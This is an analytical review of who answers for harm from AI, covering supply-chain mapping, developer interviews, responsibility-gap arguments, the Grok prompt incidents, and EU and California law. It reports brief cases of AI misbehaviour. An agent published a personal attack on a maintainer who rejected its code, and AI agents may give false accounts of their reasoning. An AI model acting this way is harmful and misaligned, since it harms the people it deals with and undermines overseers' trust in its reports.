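The AI supply chain is the series of organisations that provide the data, models, tools and services used to build an AI product. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to find out who is in it, using a broad definition that also includes chipmakers, investors and regulators. They started with 36 large model developers and searched the web month by month for their deals and partnerships from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, which yielded about 9,700 organisations and other actors. After they removed some of these, including those that appeared rarely, the map had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

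Some of the chains in the network are several steps long. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Scale AI, which prepares training data, has worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a flaw in its methods could turn up in the products of four competitors. The network also contains loops, in which a company is both supplier and customer of another, directly or through other companies, so it makes little sense to ask which of them was upstream.

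The figures include investments and regulatory actions as well as supplies of models or data, and they can count a relationship several times if the press reported it in several months. Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every field they examined. One had an error, and they could not check the other four. The map covers the big developers best, draws mostly on English-language coverage, and omits private deals. It also doesn't show which components went into a particular product, so the patient with the melanoma could use it to list companies to ask, but not to learn which of their employees chose the photographs.

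### How developers see their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Nearly all acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought addressing that harm was someone else's job, almost always at another point in the supply chain.

That point depended on their position in the chain. One participant far from any end use compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. If a customer used it to make pipe for gun barrels, he did not see how he could stop that. An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built demonstrations of machine translation, did not think it was his job to address bias in the output. He believed the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Closer to the users, a technical lead at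 a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry worried about flaws that could damage its reputation. But he was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers, and he wanted no part in those conversations.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes ignorance of other people's work look like good engineering. The translation engineer reasoned that he was not fully responsible for the framework he used because it was open source. His reasoning is a problem for the hope that open code will restore accountability, since being able to inspect a component does not make people feel obliged to inspect it.

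These beliefs do not settle who is responsible. The pipe-maker's argument is reasonable for a tool with thousands of harmless uses, but much less reasonable once he knows what a particular customer is making. The translation engineer's client might well have assumed that the engineer had already checked for bias, in which case nobody checked. The study can't show how common these attitudes were, because the sample was small and came partly through personal contacts and referrals. It also predates ChatGPT, which brought many more companies into the chain.

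Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023), in *Many hands make many fingers to point*, interviewed 26 people in AI research, law and policy. Participants described how dividing design, development, deployment and regulation among many parties hinders accountability. Users who do not understand a system cannot contest what it does to them, so Slota and colleagues want systems that people can challenge and adjust while using them. This proposal focuses on giving the people harmed some power rather than on finding who is to blame. The participants were experts, though, rather than people harmed by AI, and the technology company Cisco paid for the research.

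Later research found that people still struggled to attribute responsibility for AI's effects on society. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, identified this as one of four challenges, based on 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021, 27 more in 2023, and an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts.

### An unauthorised change to Grok

Sometimes a company quickly blames one person for a failure. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, receives a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, along with each user's message. In February 2025 users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking. In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa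 in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said that it had bypassed the company's review process. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

If this account is accurate, whoever changed the prompt in May deserves blame. But the promise implies that until then an employee could change what Grok told millions of people without anyone else's approval. Somebody had designed the procedure that way or left it that way, which makes this a case of what Thompson calls design responsibility. The managers could perhaps plead ignorance in February, but by May they had seen one employee change the prompt alone and had three months to act. Perhaps they did tighten the procedure and the second change got in by another route. xAI did not discuss this in its May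 statement or name anyone in charge of the review process.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see what has changed but not who approved it, and the prompts are only one part of the system. In July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, xAI attributed them to outdated code that had been active for 16 hours. xAI blamed a bug this time instead of an employee, but there was still the question of who had checked the change before it went live.

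### "Powerful AI is coming regardless"

When harm has not happened yet, AI companies can also answer that others will build powerful AI if they do not. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the company's position as a "calculated bet". Anthropic thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the field to less careful ones.

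On its own, the claim that AI is coming anyway is the excuse from alternative cause. Anthropic goes further and justifies its participation by claiming that the result is better than if it had stayed out. Like any claim that someone else would have done worse, this needs evidence about both Anthropic's own conduct and the company that would likely have taken its place. It also requires that Anthropic's participation not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit, and each company that joins because it considers powerful AI inevitable makes its arrival a little more certain.

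Critics dispute that Anthropic uses its position well. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included safety researchers and also accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, so not every signer necessarily wants Anthropic to stop.

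Anthropic had defended the February decision by arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This applies the original justification to a safeguard that was supposed to make Anthropic the more careful developer. Used this way, the argument could excuse almost any step as long as one rival is worse. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said what it would refuse to do even if its rivals did it. The critics' charge does not settle which developer is safer either, because an unsafe company can still be safer than the one that would take its place.

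## Responsibility gaps from unpredictable machines, and attempts to close them

In most cases of many hands, someone with enough time and access could have worked out in advance what the product would do. This is less true of machines that learn. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that such machines can cause harm that no human could predict or control well enough to be responsible for.

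1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to bring about a different result.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack this knowledge and control, because the machine changes its own rules with experience.
3. Its users lack them too, because no manual can tell them exactly what it will do.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
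5. So when it causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Ordinarily, a product's instructions divide responsibility between maker and user. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but not what the lift will do on a given morning. The lift learns by trial and error, so its design makes some errors unavoidable.

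Matthias more or less assumed the fourth premise. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) support it in *No One to Blame* by arguing that nobody can jail software or make it feel remorse, so punishment cannot affect it. They add that better engineering will not change this, but Matthias's argument only needs the premise to hold for the machines people use now.

Harm without a culprit is not new. Matthias agreed that if an operator on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worried that such cases would multiply as people came to depend on learning machines.

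### One engineer, or forty

Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands can each occur without the other. Suppose one engineer designs, installs and runs the lift that strands the executive. She did everything, so an investigator only needs to find out whether she could have foreseen what happened.

Now suppose the lift follows fixed rules written by 40 people at three companies. One company's rule sends idle lifts to the lobby, and another's makes lifts skip calls from high floors while the lobby is busy. Together the rules strand people on the 34th floor every weekday at nine. Anyone who had tested them together would have found the fault, but nobody had that job. Although this lift is predictable, it is still hard to say who should be held responsible for the fault.

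Good records of each person's decisions would help with the second lift but not with the first, the learning lift. The engineer there needs better tests, limits on what the lift may try, or a person who can step in.

AI agents combine the two problems. An agent pursues a goal through many steps, using outside tools, with little human supervision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user sets the goal while the agent chooses the means, which can include bringing in other AI systems and making payments. The developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, doesn't know how people will use it, and the user who knows the task may not know those weaknesses. Some risks appear only when components from different companies interact. An agent can also lengthen the chain while it runs by starting sub-agents that start others.

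Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-looking identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The framework's developers, model providers, plugin authors and the operator had all contributed to the agent, and the framework's licence disclaimed liability.

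Nguyen and colleagues checked OpenClaw for 20 conditions that undermine accountability and found 17. They argue that no amount of effort can achieve accountability under such an arrangement, though changing the arrangement might. The operator's anonymity looks fixable, for instance by requiring people to register their agents. But naming the operator would address only the problem of many hands. The operator could still say that nobody would expect a coding assistant to publish a personal attack.

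### Is there really a gap?

An obvious objection is that somebody chose to release the unpredictable system. Matthias accepted that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but thought this was different from being responsible for stranding the executive. He also did not think statistics closed the gap, because a manufacturer can know that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best without knowing which ones will fail, or when.

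The distinction is sound, but it leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Matthias supposed. Thompson's standard for negligence, which requires only that mistakes of that kind were likely, can be applied to many AI agents too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Later, an improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody could have predicted that it would order fish, but after the first trial anyone could have expected customers to talk it into bad deals.

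Matthias's medical example also shows how the gap can shrink. A program checks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist, and its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias concluded that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm. It seems better to say that the programmer is responsible for the trade-off but deserves no blame, because the programmer can justify it. A gap then remains only when people took reasonable care and had no reason to expect that kind of harm.

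Another objection is that people have always delegated work to employees and machines they could not fully control, and the law has coped. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, reply that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine is not absolute but depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. Comparing AI to earlier forms of delegation therefore leaves the problem of foresight unsolved. They also think AI agents are harder to predict than staff, because an agent may confuse correlation with causation, tolerate risks that its user would not, or give a false account of its own reasoning.

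Yet they grant that regulated firms have always been responsible for what their staff do. Lawmakers could make firms responsible for AI agents in the same way, without pretending that the firms foresaw everything the agents would do. Victims could then claim compensation from the firm even if no one is to blame for the harm.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "the gap" as one thing. Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, liability included. As Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, recount, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps:

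- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain the harm to the people it affected.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain to the public a decision that relied on AI.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build and use a system do not recognise or take up their duty to prevent harm.

The engineer with the learning lift may deserve no blame but still owe the executive an explanation, and she has a duty to stop it from happening again. Dividing the gap this way does not close the culpability gap, but it keeps people from inferring the other three from it. Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a serious problem, because they think existing institutions can handle them. That is more plausible for compensation than for blame, since an insurer can pay for the executive's loss but cannot take the blame for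 it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, observe that organisations with overlapping duties can back each other up, but that shared responsibility can also end up held by no one. On this view, sharing responsibility leaves a gap only when people manage it badly. Managing it well means assigning duties to named parties and checking that nothing is left uncovered. This is harder with agents because companies often keep what they know about risks confidential and some risks appear only in use, so whoever assigns the duties would have to keep revising them.

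### The Accountability Horizon

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga published a theorem that sets a limit on what management can achieve. They model a group of people and AI agents and ask how to divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. An acceptable division must meet four conditions:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome in advance, knowing what they knew and did.
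3. At least one share is above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into crumbs.
4. The shares add up to one.

Trouble arises when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For example, a diagnostic AI informs a treatment AI, which advises a doctor, whose decisions feed back into the diagnostic AI. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how much of its behaviour falls outside human approval by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's.

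Let *a* be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in a loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can total at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than one when *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. They call 1 − 1/*n* the Accountability Horizon. With three members, it is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

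Above the threshold, audits and oversight boards do not help, because they do not make anything more foreseeable. Tools that make an agent's beliefs more transparent can help, but only by lowering its autonomy score. The theorem also assumes that the feedback settles into a stable pattern, and it does not apply where information flows only from the AI to a human decision-maker.

A critic could reject the second condition because it may leave most of the responsibility with nobody even when no AI is involved. If a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of hitting somebody on the way home, and does hit somebody, the condition caps his share of the responsibility at a thousandth. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least one. The cap of 1 − *a* is also doubtful when an outcome is common. If a trading loop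 loses money on 95 days in 100, everyone in it can foresee a loss, however independent the AI agents are.

The fourth condition treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided among people, whereas Nissenbaum held that several people can each be fully accountable for the same harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the condition by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can make each of several defendants pay for the whole harm, but that rule fits Nissenbaum's view better than theirs. They accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible collectively.

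The theorem is also an odd guide to who should answer for AI. AI agents can receive shares of responsibility, so a division may count as acceptable even if software carries two thirds of the total. The threshold rises with the size of the loop, to 0.9 for ten members, so adding more members makes it easier to allocate all the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the model on 3,000 simulated groups. The tests confirmed that the model is internally consistent, but did not show that real companies or hospitals resemble it.

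### Who is made to answer

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, and sorted them by who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then read the reports on 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response. The editors had meant to record official replies from developers and deployers, but only 5 of the 163 reports they had tagged as responses were such replies. Others quoted a company blaming a supplier or a customer, or described how victims and lawmakers had reacted.

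Companies that were easy to identify were no more likely to answer. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. Incidents where the developer and deployer were both unknown made up 9.4 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After reports that AI-generated nude images of pupils were circulating at a school in New Jersey, parents, the school, the police and members of Congress took action. Such responses are evidence of public anger at having nobody to hold accountable.

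Who was harmed also seemed to matter, though the evidence is a comparison of two cases. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an investigation within a month in a case where it had harmed an organisation. More generally, companies gave more substantial answers when a regulator or court could compel them. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The database relies on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, so its percentages do not show how often companies answer for AI harm in general.

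Experts have clearer views about who ought to act. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to survey 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. On a five-point scale, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 (highly or primarily responsible) for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

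These ratings mainly concern forward-looking responsibility. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a developer could score highly because it has the skills to prevent a harm, whether or not it would deserve blame afterwards. They did not ask the experts to rate the three parts separately. The experts also partly selected themselves, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Even so, the survey is evidence against the idea that unpredictable AI leaves nobody with a duty to act. A developer that cannot foresee what its model will do can still have a duty to test it, restrict it or delay its release.

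### What the law settles

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these duties into law. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it divides them among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, which are often built on those models, and deployers, who use the systems. Under an amendment that the EU finally approved in June 2026, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes and allow testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. These requirements address the split in knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe. But the amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

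Makers of the outside tools that an agent uses have no role of their own in this scheme. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies tools for it, but it exempts most free, open-source tools, and an agent may find tools while running that no agreement covers. The Act deals with forward-looking duties and accountability to regulators, and does not settle who is to blame for a particular injury or who must compensate the victim.

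The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with compensation. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. This spares victims much of the problem of many hands, but it settles only liability. Victims must still show that the product was defective, and unpredictable behaviour is not always a defect. The directive would not help Matthias's executive, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

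California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is aimed more directly at the responsibility gap. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law likewise concerns only liability, and it does not make anyone liable by itself. Defendants can still dispute causation, point to other people's fault or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so much of Matthias's argument about foresight is still available to them.
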